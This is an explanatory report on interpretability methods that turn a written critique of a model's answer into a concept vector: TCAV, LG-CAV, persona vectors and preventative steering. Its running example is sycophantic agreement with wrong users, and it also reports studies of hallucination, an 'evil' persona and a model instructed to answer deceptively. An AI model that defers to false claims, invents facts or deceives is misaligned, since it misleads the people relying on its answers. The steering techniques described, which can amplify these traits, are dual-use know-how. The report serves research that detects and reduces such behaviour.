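# Turning a Criticism into a Concept Vector and Finding It Inside a Language Model

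## What it means to find a criticism inside a model

A large language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of similar computing blocks. Researchers in the field of interpretability study these numbers to try to explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. In much of this work, they pick a concept they can name, such as refusal or the colour red, look for the pattern of numbers that accompanies it, and check how changing the pattern affects the output.

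The concept can also come from a complaint. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, the model agrees, and the user later writes "you agreed with me although I was wrong". That sentence is a critique, a natural-language statement of what is wrong with a model's response. Finding the same fault inside the model takes four steps.

1. State the concept, so that anyone could judge any response for it.
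2. Make a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the concept among the model's own numbers.
3. Locate it: find the places in the model where the vector picks the concept out.
4. Test the match, to see whether it means anything.

No established method carries a critique through all four steps, though several systems cover some of them. The result of stating the concept also has no settled name, so this report uses the working term "feedback concept" for the property that a critique says a response has too much or too little of. Researchers speak of concepts, features or behaviours, depending on the method.

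The main reason to look for a criticism inside a model is that training on human judgement tends to discard the critique. When a person compares two answers and prefers the second, the resulting label is the same whether the first answer rambled or gave in to a false claim. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much of the critique's language they keep. Some methods train on the full text, while others use it only to filter outputs or reduce it to a score for each reasoning step. Preference labels come last, as the "maximal compression" of verbal feedback, although the paper concedes that cheap machine-made labels increasingly justify the loss. A concept vector would also lose information, since a single direction can't represent the critic's reasons or suggested repair. But it would keep the subject of the complaint,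 and researchers could compare the vector with what the model computed while it wrote the answer.

### Stating the concept

The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers who read properties from a model's numbers have to choose the property in advance, and that the technique mostly helps people who already expect a particular property to matter. The same applies to critiques. A critique gives researchers a property to expect but doesn't define it, and the running example leaves a surprising amount of the definition open.

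Finding a criticism inside a model starts with deciding which fault it describes. "You agreed with me although I was wrong" might mean that the answer was false, or that the model gave up a correct answer because the user said something else. If the model would have got the question wrong anyway, only the first is true. If the user was in fact right, there is no fault to find. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, study this behaviour as sycophancy, the usual term for excessive agreement with the user or flattery. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't mistake ignorance for deference, and then sort the answers using a grid.

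| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The critique describes the top right cell. Its opposite should be giving the correct answer whatever the user claims, which covers the whole left column. "Disagreement" would be a worse choice, because a model pushed towards it would start to contradict users who are right.

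Genuine agreement is the hardest behavior to distinguish from sycophantic agreement because the text can be identical, with the model repeating the user's number in both cases. Politeness and praise can also be mistaken for sycophantic agreement. An answer such as "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both flattery and sycophantic agreement, and a critic may object to only one of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore vary praise and correctness independently in their examples. They also add control phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which has the grammatical form of praise but doesn't flatter.

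The remaining question is how much the complaint covers. "Caving in" could mean only agreeing with a user who names a wrong answer, or it could also include backing down when a user keeps asking "Are you sure?" Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the two behaviors depend on different parts of the three models they studied. A concept broad enough to cover both may make sense in English and still have no single counterpart inside the model.

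### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through the model's layers (30 or fewer in some models, 80 or more in others), and each layer produces a new list for each token, typically several thousand numbers long (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An answer of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activations, and a researcher who has only the critique doesn't know which of them to examine. Common shortcuts are to use the last token, which has access to everything before it, or to average over all tokens. Neither is always best. When Hazenoot and colleagues looked for environmental, social and governance themes in company reports, the last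 token worked best for the environmental theme, but for the other two it worked better to take the largest value each number reached anywhere in the sentence.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the result one token at a time. Both add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation after layer ℓ is

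h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, where later layers can read whatever an earlier layer adds. That makes it a natural place to look for a concept.

A single unit of the network, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for a concept such as deference to the user in patterns across the whole list of numbers. Three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Four thousand numbers do the same in a space of four thousand dimensions, which nobody can draw but where the arithmetic is the same. A concept vector is a direction in this space that is meant to represent one concept.

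The claim that models represent concepts as directions is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularized it in 2022 with the wording "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. A large share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools. The strong version is that models represent all features as directions, but it has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that models represent some features this way, and it is hard to see what could refute it. Neither version settles whether a model represents a particular criticism as a direction. Lee and colleagues argue that a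 claim of this kind is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and set of examples. The assumption to check is therefore that this concept, in this model and at this layer, lies roughly along a line.

### A worked example

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is to take the difference of means, which is the average of the activations for answers that have the concept minus the average for answers that lack it.

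In a toy model, each activation has only three numbers. Two answers that drew the complaint have activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (2, 2, 0). Two acceptable answers have activations (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0), which average to (0, 2, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the concept vector w = (2, 0, 0).

Suppose a new answer has the activation (1.5, 4, 1). We score it by multiplying it with w entry by entry and adding the products: 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 3. The midpoint between the two averages, (1, 2, 0), scores 2, so the new answer falls on the criticised side. Dividing both scores by the length of w, which is 2, gives projections, or distances along the direction, of 1.5 and 1. The large second number, 4, does not affect the result because the second entry of w is 0. The rule does not separate all of its own examples, since the criticised answer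 (1, 3, 0) and the accepted answer (1, 1, 0) both score 2.

The second number drops out of w only because both groups average 2 on it. Suppose that number tracks politeness, and the accepted answers had instead been curt, at (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their average would be (0, 0, 0), and the difference of means would be (2, 2, 0), which weights politeness as heavily as the complaint. The arithmetic would be correct, but the vector would be wrong because it would include a look-alike that nobody excluded at the start.

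Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The muddled vector (2, 2, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (2, 0, 0), so the muddling has changed its direction.

In real models, the vectors for two different concepts can be almost identical in some layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for genuine and for sycophantic agreement on nine datasets, then compared the main direction of each set. The cosine similarity was about 0.99 between layers 2 and 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. A researcher who took the sycophancy vector from an early layer would have detected agreement in general,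 and would have flagged agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

### Other tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The midpoint rule above is a crude probe; training an ordinary probe adjusts its weights to sort the labelled examples as well as possible. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. Successful sorting therefore doesn't establish that there is a consistent direction, which a researcher needs to change the concept as well as detect it.

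Researchers commonly change the activation in one of two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector to the activation while the model runs. Adding −0.5 times w to (1.5, 4, 1) gives (0.5, 4, 1), which has a score of 1 and is on the accepted side. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which here leaves (0, 4, 1). The model then finishes its computation from the changed activation, and the researcher looks at its output.

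A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It might rewrite (1.5, 4, 1) as 1.5 times (1, 0, 0) plus 1 times (0, 4, 1), with 0 times every other vector. Each vector in the dictionary is called a feature, and real dictionaries hold thousands. A feature usually has a short text label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes how researchers obtain these labels by showing a second language model the passages on which the feature is most active and asking what they have in common. Labels are attractive to anyone who starts from a critique because they are already in words, but they can be poor. In the study that introduced this labelling method, on the neurons of an older model, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels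 scored 0.8 or better out of 1 when another model used them to predict the neuron's activity.

### Readable, used, responsible

Suppose the vector for "agreed although the user was wrong" scores high on the answer that drew the complaint. A researcher who then says the fault has been found inside the model is making three claims: that the concept can be read from the activations, that the model uses it, and that it caused the criticised answer. Each claim needs its own evidence, so the high score alone does not establish all three.

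Reading is the easiest to establish. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors of Vennemeyer and colleagues scored an answer with the behaviour in question higher than one without it more than 97% of the time. This shows that the information is present in those layers, but not that anything later in the model depends on it.

Information that a probe can read at one layer often has no effect there on what the model does. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but interventions at that layer had no effect, and the model began to use the information only near layer 36. The study tested one model on 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other models. Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can read little from them. *Causality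 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between what a truthfulness probe reads and what the model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, broke the activations into SAE features, and ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Ablating features from both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. So the model may not use most of what a good probe reads. Removing the features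 that affected the answers also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true", regardless of the facts, and accuracy did not improve. Deleting the concept associated with a fault may therefore not fix the fault.

The evidence that a model uses the concept is better for sycophancy. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B along the vector for sycophantic agreement, the rate of that behaviour changed by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the rate of the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The vector therefore influences what the model writes, although the researchers defined the concept themselves rather than taking it from a user's complaint. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several structures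 in the model that affect it.

A model can have a mechanism that did not cause the particular answer being criticised. For instance, it may have a working mechanism for deferring to users but give a wrong answer that it would have given even if the user had stated no opinion. The concept vector might still score high, and the critique would then be wrong about the cause.

The design of Chen and colleagues comes closest to ruling this out. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly by themselves but incorrectly when the prompt added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B it began to return at around layer 12, so the opinion was already affecting the model's processing several layers before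 the model's answer became fixed at layer 17. The team traced the opinion's effect to a small set of attention heads, the units that make up the attention component. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely reduced accuracy on the questions without an opinion. In two other models the effect was spread over more heads.

These results are averages over many questions, and they concern attention heads, not a vector made from a critique. A user's complaint is about one conversation. To show that the concept caused the wrong answer there, a researcher would first have to replay the conversation without the user's false claim and confirm that the model answers correctly. The researcher would then have to restore the claim, remove the concept from the activations, and check whether the model answers correctly again.

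## Concept vectors for image classifiers, from example pictures to text descriptions

Researchers developed much of the concept-vector method using image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". A classifier is easier to study than a language model because it gives one answer per picture and a score for every class. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the score, were a popular way to explain a classifier's answers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that a saliency map covers only one picture and that users can't choose which concept it shows. Their method lets users name a concept, such as stripes, and measures how much that concept matters to a whole class.

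### Testing with concept activation vectors

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user collects some pictures that show the concept and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept pictures' activations. Some later versions instead use the difference between the two sets' mean activations, which is much faster to compute.

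The next step is to find out whether the network's answer depends on this direction. Let a(x) be the activation for picture x, v the concept vector scaled to length 1, and g_k the rest of the network, which turns an activation into a score for class k. TCAV computes how fast the score changes as the activation moves along v:

S(x) = lim_(ε→0) [g_k(a(x) + εv) − g_k(a(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(a(x)) · v

This is the directional derivative. The gradient ∇g_k lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation, and scoring it against v, as in the earlier toy model, gives the rate along v. If S(x) is positive for a zebra picture, a slight push towards "striped" would raise its zebra score. The calculation amounts to steering by an infinitely small step, so it tests whether the network is sensitive to the direction, which a probe's accuracy can't show. The TCAV score is the share of pictures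 in the class for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV score = (class-k pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all class-k pictures)

In a toy network with three numbers per activation, suppose v is (1, 0, 0) and four zebra pictures have the gradients (0.5, 0.2, 0), (0.3, −0.1, 0.4), (0.01, 0.6, 0) and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3). The derivatives along v are 0.5, 0.3, 0.01 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

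A score like this could arise by chance, because a linear classifier will produce a vector even if the "concept" pictures are a random collection. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they take to mean no effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the no-effect value for each layer and class. They train vectors with random pictures in place of the concept pictures and average the scores of those vectors.

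Many of the results on two widely used classifiers were unsurprising, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed unintended associations, such as one between "female" and the class "apron". To check the scores against an approximate ground truth, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They varied how often the caption was wrong, then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, whereas for cucumbers the balance between picture and caption depended on the training set. When 50 people judged two of these networks from saliency maps, they picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with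 50% for guessing.

The study also includes a doctor's criticism of a model, stated in words. The team applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2), and TCAV showed that aneurysms typical of level 2 scored relatively high for level 1. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for level 1. She could name the fault because TCAV had already measured the concept. To start from her complaint, someone would first have had to collect pictures of such aneurysms, and TCAV had no step for making the correction.

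### Unstable scores and tangled concepts

The random pictures make the score less reliable than the formula suggests. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept has any consistent effect. They prove that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the score may not fall at all if some pictures have a derivative of zero.

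Suppose a new batch of random pictures turns v in the toy network by about 2 degrees, to roughly (1, −0.04, 0). The third picture's derivative changes from 0.01 to 0.01 − 0.024 = −0.014, while the other three keep their signs. The TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although v has barely moved. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets how steep it is. With α = 10, the third picture would contribute 0.54 before the turn and 0.44 after it, instead of 1 and 0. The smoothing matters most for borderline concepts, where the sign is least reliable.

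More pictures won't help if the concept is entangled with another one. Nicolson and colleagues built artificial pictures in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. The network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on redness. "Red" still got a high TCAV score, because the vector for red partly pointed towards triangles. A significance test can't detect this problem, since every run gives the same misleading result.

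Kim and colleagues address this problem in TCAV with relative concept vectors. They train the linear classifier to distinguish one concept from a related one, such as brown hair from black hair, instead of from random pictures. For the complaint about caving in, the classifier would be trained to distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, since any kind of agreement would stand out from random text.

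The choice of layer can also reverse the conclusion. In the artificial pictures, Nicolson and colleagues could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy, yet "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next. They suggest that vectors from different layers capture different parts of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

### From pictures to descriptions

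Collecting pictures for every concept takes a lot of work, and a critic supplies words. Recommender systems could start from words in a limited way. In *Fast Multi-Step Critiquing for VAE-based Recommender Systems* (2021), the user criticises a suggestion by picking a keyphrase, and the system encodes the choice as a vector that it uses to update its vector for the user. To work from any description of a picture, researchers turned to CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and texts in a shared space, so that a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

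CLIP's vectors can't be used directly in another classifier, because each network has its own activation space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) ran the same pictures through both networks and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from the classifier's activations to CLIP's. They could then compare any mapped picture with the CLIP vector for a phrase such as "red food", without collecting examples of red food. The method takes little computation because one map serves every concept. But the comparison takes place in CLIP's space, and the method doesn't adjust the map for individual concepts.

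In *LG-CAV* (short for "language-guided concept activation vector"), Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) train a separate vector for each description inside the classifier's own space. They call the classifier they want to explain the target model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a pool of unlabelled probe images. The team used 1,000 per concept, half of them the pictures that CLIP matched best with the description and half the ones it matched worst.
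2. Score each probe image by the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the description. To depend less on one wording, the method averages the text vectors of several phrasings, such as "a bright photo of" and "a cropped photo of" the concept.
3. Rescale the scores, because similarities in CLIP and in the target model have different averages and spreads. If CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and similarities between pictures in the target model average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then a CLIP score of 0.24 becomes 0.70. Both lie two standard deviations above average.
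4. Train a vector v in the target model so that its similarity to each picture's activation reproduces the rescaled score.

With f(x) for the target model's activation and s(x) for the rescaled score, the last step minimises

L(v) = average over probe images of [cos(v, f(x)) − s(x)]²

This training updates only v and leaves both networks unchanged. Without the rescaling, the vectors did worse than ordinary TCAV vectors on every architecture.

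The team tested the method on nine classifiers from four families (ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and vision transformers), using 17,746 pictures and 468 concepts from Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with visual concepts. They measured concept accuracy and alignment. Concept accuracy is how often a vector correctly separates pictures with the concept from an equal number without it, so guessing scores 50%. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the gradient of the score for a related class.

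| Target model | Accuracy, TCAV vector | Accuracy, text-to-concept | Accuracy, LG-CAV | Alignment, TCAV vector | Alignment, LG-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.5% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| VGG-13 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | 65.4% | 67.2% | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.26 |

To get these gains, Huang and colleagues gave the method a text description of each concept, along with 10 labelled pictures with the concept and 10 without it. They used the pictures with the concept to decide which probe images should count most. The figures therefore show that a description improves a vector made from a few examples, but not how good a vector made from a description alone would be.

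### Correcting the classifier

The team did use descriptions alone to correct classifiers, the step the eye doctor lacked. They first paired each class with a description. For a set of 40 classes, they wrote the descriptions by hand, such as a cat with orange, gold and red stripes for "tiger cat". For each of the 1,000 classes k in ImageNet, a standard picture collection, they found the class k′ the model most often confused with it and used "a photo of class k, not k′". This wording has the form of a criticism, although it relies on CLIP to interpret the word "not".

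They then retrained the classifier's final layer for 20 passes through the data and gave more weight to pictures that matched the concept vector. Picture x in a class of n pictures gets the weight

w(x) = n · exp(cos(v, f(x))) / Σ exp(cos(v, f(x′)))

where the sum runs over all pictures x′ in the class. The reweighting is gentle. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so no picture can count more than e², or about 7.4 times, as much as another.

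On all of ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.76% to 70.26%. The largest gain among the nine classifiers was 0.68 percentage points on all of ImageNet and 0.91 points on the 40 classes. The gains are small but larger than the variation between runs. It is less clear that the concepts produced them, because the ImageNet comparison doesn't include a classifier whose final layer was retrained in the same way with equal or random weights. Training the final layer to imitate CLIP's predictions, without concept vectors, raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 69.93%.

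### Borrowing a concept from a helper model

LG-CAV trains its vector to reproduce CLIP's scores. If CLIP wrongly scores any tall building as a skyscraper, a perfectly trained vector will repeat the error. If the target model doesn't represent skyscrapers at all, training will still produce a vector from whatever in the activations varies with CLIP's scores. The vector may therefore reflect CLIP's concept without corresponding to anything the target model uses to classify pictures.

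The quality checks only partly address this. Concept accuracy is the most independent check because it uses Broden's human labels, but it tests whether a concept can be read from the classifier's activations, not whether the classifier uses it. The score also depends on CLIP. For ResNet-18, replacing CLIP with EVA-CLIP, a more accurate variant, raised it from 77.5% to 79.9%. For the vectors made from descriptions alone, the team took the 50 test pictures that CLIP matched best with each description and counted how many were among the vector's own top 100. Between 73% and 86% were, compared with about 5% for random vectors. This shows that the vectors successfully copy CLIP's matches, but it can't reveal mistakes in those matches because they were treated as the correct answers.

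A different problem with the alignment measure is that it can penalise accurate vectors. A language model decided which concepts and classes were related by comparing their names, and a vector scores well if the target classifier's gradients match those judgements. But a classifier may not use the concept that its class name suggests. If a network recognised cucumbers only from the caption, moving along an accurate vector for "green" should barely change its cucumber score, and the vector would be marked down for this. TCAV was useful because it could show that a network relied on something unexpected.

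The same difficulty arises with a criticism of a language model's answer, such as "it gave in to the user". If a second model decides which answers fit the criticism, the vector will reproduce that model's mistakes. Comparing some of its judgements with human ones would help catch them.

### What replaced these methods for language models

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses the CLIP approach for image classifiers, fitting the same kind of linear map as Moayeri and colleagues. The approach doesn't transfer directly to a language model, because the model's activations come from text and its faults, such as deference, aren't visible in pictures. A free-form answer also has no single class score to differentiate, though a researcher could use the probability of one particular reply.

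Researchers working with language models also use concept vectors, but they often steer with the vector at full size instead of taking a derivative along it. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work that steers models this way to guide the text they generate or to control traits such as honesty. The examples can also come from a description, but a language model takes CLIP's place. It writes prompts that should bring out the described trait or its opposite, and the target model's answers supply the activations.

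## Persona vectors: from a described trait to a direction

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a procedure that turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into a concept vector, which they call a persona vector. Nobody has to collect examples by hand. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the procedure can in principle handle any trait that someone can define. The team concentrated on evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

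### From a description to a vector

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues later reran the procedure on the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026). With their settings, the steps for sycophancy are as follows.

1. A language model reads the description and writes questions that give a model the chance to be sycophantic. It also writes five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that ask for sycophancy and five that ask for the opposite.
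2. The target model answers 20 questions under every system prompt, 10 times each. This gives 1,000 answers on each side.
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence. The researchers drop answers with a coherence below 50. From the sycophantic side they keep answers that score at least 50 for sycophancy, and from the other side those that score less than 50.
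4. The target model rereads each remaining answer together with its prompt. The researchers average the activations over the answer's tokens, then over all answers on the same side, and subtract one side from the other.
5. They repeat the subtraction at every layer and keep the layer where steering with the vector has the most effect.

For a prompt x and an answer y, let ā_ℓ(x, y) be the average activation at layer ℓ over the tokens of y. The persona vector is

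v_ℓ = mean of ā_ℓ(x, y) over sycophantic answers − mean of ā_ℓ(x, y) over the other answers

Averaging within each answer first stops long answers from dominating the overall mean. If a two-token answer averages 4 and an eight-token answer averages 1, the mean of the two answers is 2.5, whereas pooling all ten tokens would give 1.6. Averaging over tokens suits a trait that shows throughout an answer, such as a flattering tone. It suits the complaint about 18 − 12 less well, because a model can give in with the single token "5", which has only 1% of the weight in the average of a 100-token answer.

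The fifth step finds the layer where adding the vector changes answers most, but the model may have computed the answer that drew the complaint in a different layer.

Other researchers have since applied the method more widely. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it on 53 traits and classifies how each responds as steering gets stronger. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for four traits from unfinished versions of the model OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from early in its training on general text could still steer the finished chat model, so these directions seem to form before the training that turns a model into an assistant.

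### What steering shows

Perin and colleagues tested the vectors in both directions. They added each vector while the model answered 20 evaluation questions, 10 times each. They then used system prompts to ask for the trait and subtracted the vector. The judge's average scores were:

| Model and trait | Unsteered | Vector added | Trait requested | Trait requested, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
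| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 92.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 95.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 64.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 69.9 | 12.8 |

Adding the sycophancy vector reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point in both models, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by less than three.

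The weak results for evil may reflect the limit on steering strength rather than a poor vector. The team chose the strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 70 or above, so a vector that disrupts the text at low strengths can rarely be applied strongly enough to bring out the trait. When they used the same kind of vector to edit the model's weights instead of its activations, Llama's evil score reached 63.3 and its sycophancy score 94.6.

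These scores depend heavily on the judge. The judge both selects the examples and grades the steered answers, so steering can appear to succeed even if the judge misidentifies the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that their judge generally agreed with human raters, but a new trait would need its own comparison with human ratings.

Steering can also change a trait with a vector extracted for something else. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any sycophancy labels. In the test questions, the user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 labelled question pairs. On average, vectors for three critical roles reduced the model's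 preference for the matching answer by 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet their absolute cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector never exceeded 0.17.

In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The Skeptic and Judge vectors didn't make Qwen contradict everything, since it still gave the correct fact for all 16 true and false claims in a small check. But a vector made from a critique could reduce the criticised behaviour without representing the fault.

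### Predicting a trait before the answer

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to predict behaviour. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They then took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto the persona vector. The projection correlated with the judge's score for the answer that followed, with r between 0.75 and 0.83 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none).

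Most of that correlation came from differences between types of system prompt, and the correlation among prompts of the same type was more modest. Complaints usually concern answers given under ordinary instructions, with no system prompt telling the model to flatter, so the overall correlation probably overstates how well the vector would identify such an answer.

The team then studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Some of their datasets openly displayed a trait, while others only contained errors, such as wrong answers to maths problems. Training on wrong maths answers also made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers measured how far training had moved the average activation at the last prompt token along each persona vector. This shift correlated with the corresponding trait in the model's later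 answers, with r between 0.76 and 0.97. The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with other traits, with r between 0.34 and 0.86. Many of the datasets evidently moved several traits together, so a large shift along the sycophancy vector is weaker evidence of sycophancy in particular than the first range suggests.

### Flagging training data

The projection difference estimates the effect of a dataset before anyone trains on it. For each prompt x_i, the researchers compare the dataset's answer y_i with the answer y′_i that the untrained model gives to the same prompt:

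ΔP = average over i of [ā_ℓ(x_i, y_i) − ā_ℓ(x_i, y′_i)] · v̂_ℓ

Here v̂_ℓ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose a dataset has two samples. In the first, the dataset's answer projects to 3 and the model's own answer projects to 1, a difference of 2. The second prompt asks for praise of a poem, so both answers project to 4 and the difference is 0. The dataset's score is the average of the two differences, which is 1. Without the subtraction, the second sample would look more worrying than the first, although training on it would teach the model nothing new.

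Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the score to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen samples. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed it. Anthropic reports that the method also found samples that a judge model didn't flag. For example, some requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. The drawback is that the model has to generate its own answer to every prompt in the dataset.

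### Preventative steering

Researchers can correct a sycophantic model by subtracting the sycophancy vector while it answers. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

Suppose a model's value along the sycophancy direction is 1, but matching the answers in a training set requires a value of 3. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to add the missing 2. If the researchers add the 2 themselves by applying the persona vector during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it. Once they remove the vector, the model's value should return to about 1. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine.

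In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Learning unfamiliar facts tends to make a model more likely to invent others. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on questions about the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced hallucination equally well, but accuracy on the new facts was only 37% and the MMLU score fell.

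In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results. They extracted the vectors with the original procedure and fine-tuned three models on data displaying sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100. At the highest strength they tried, preventative steering lowered the sycophancy score to 27.9 in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 76.4 in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination score stayed at 70 or above in every model. One possible reason is that they steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

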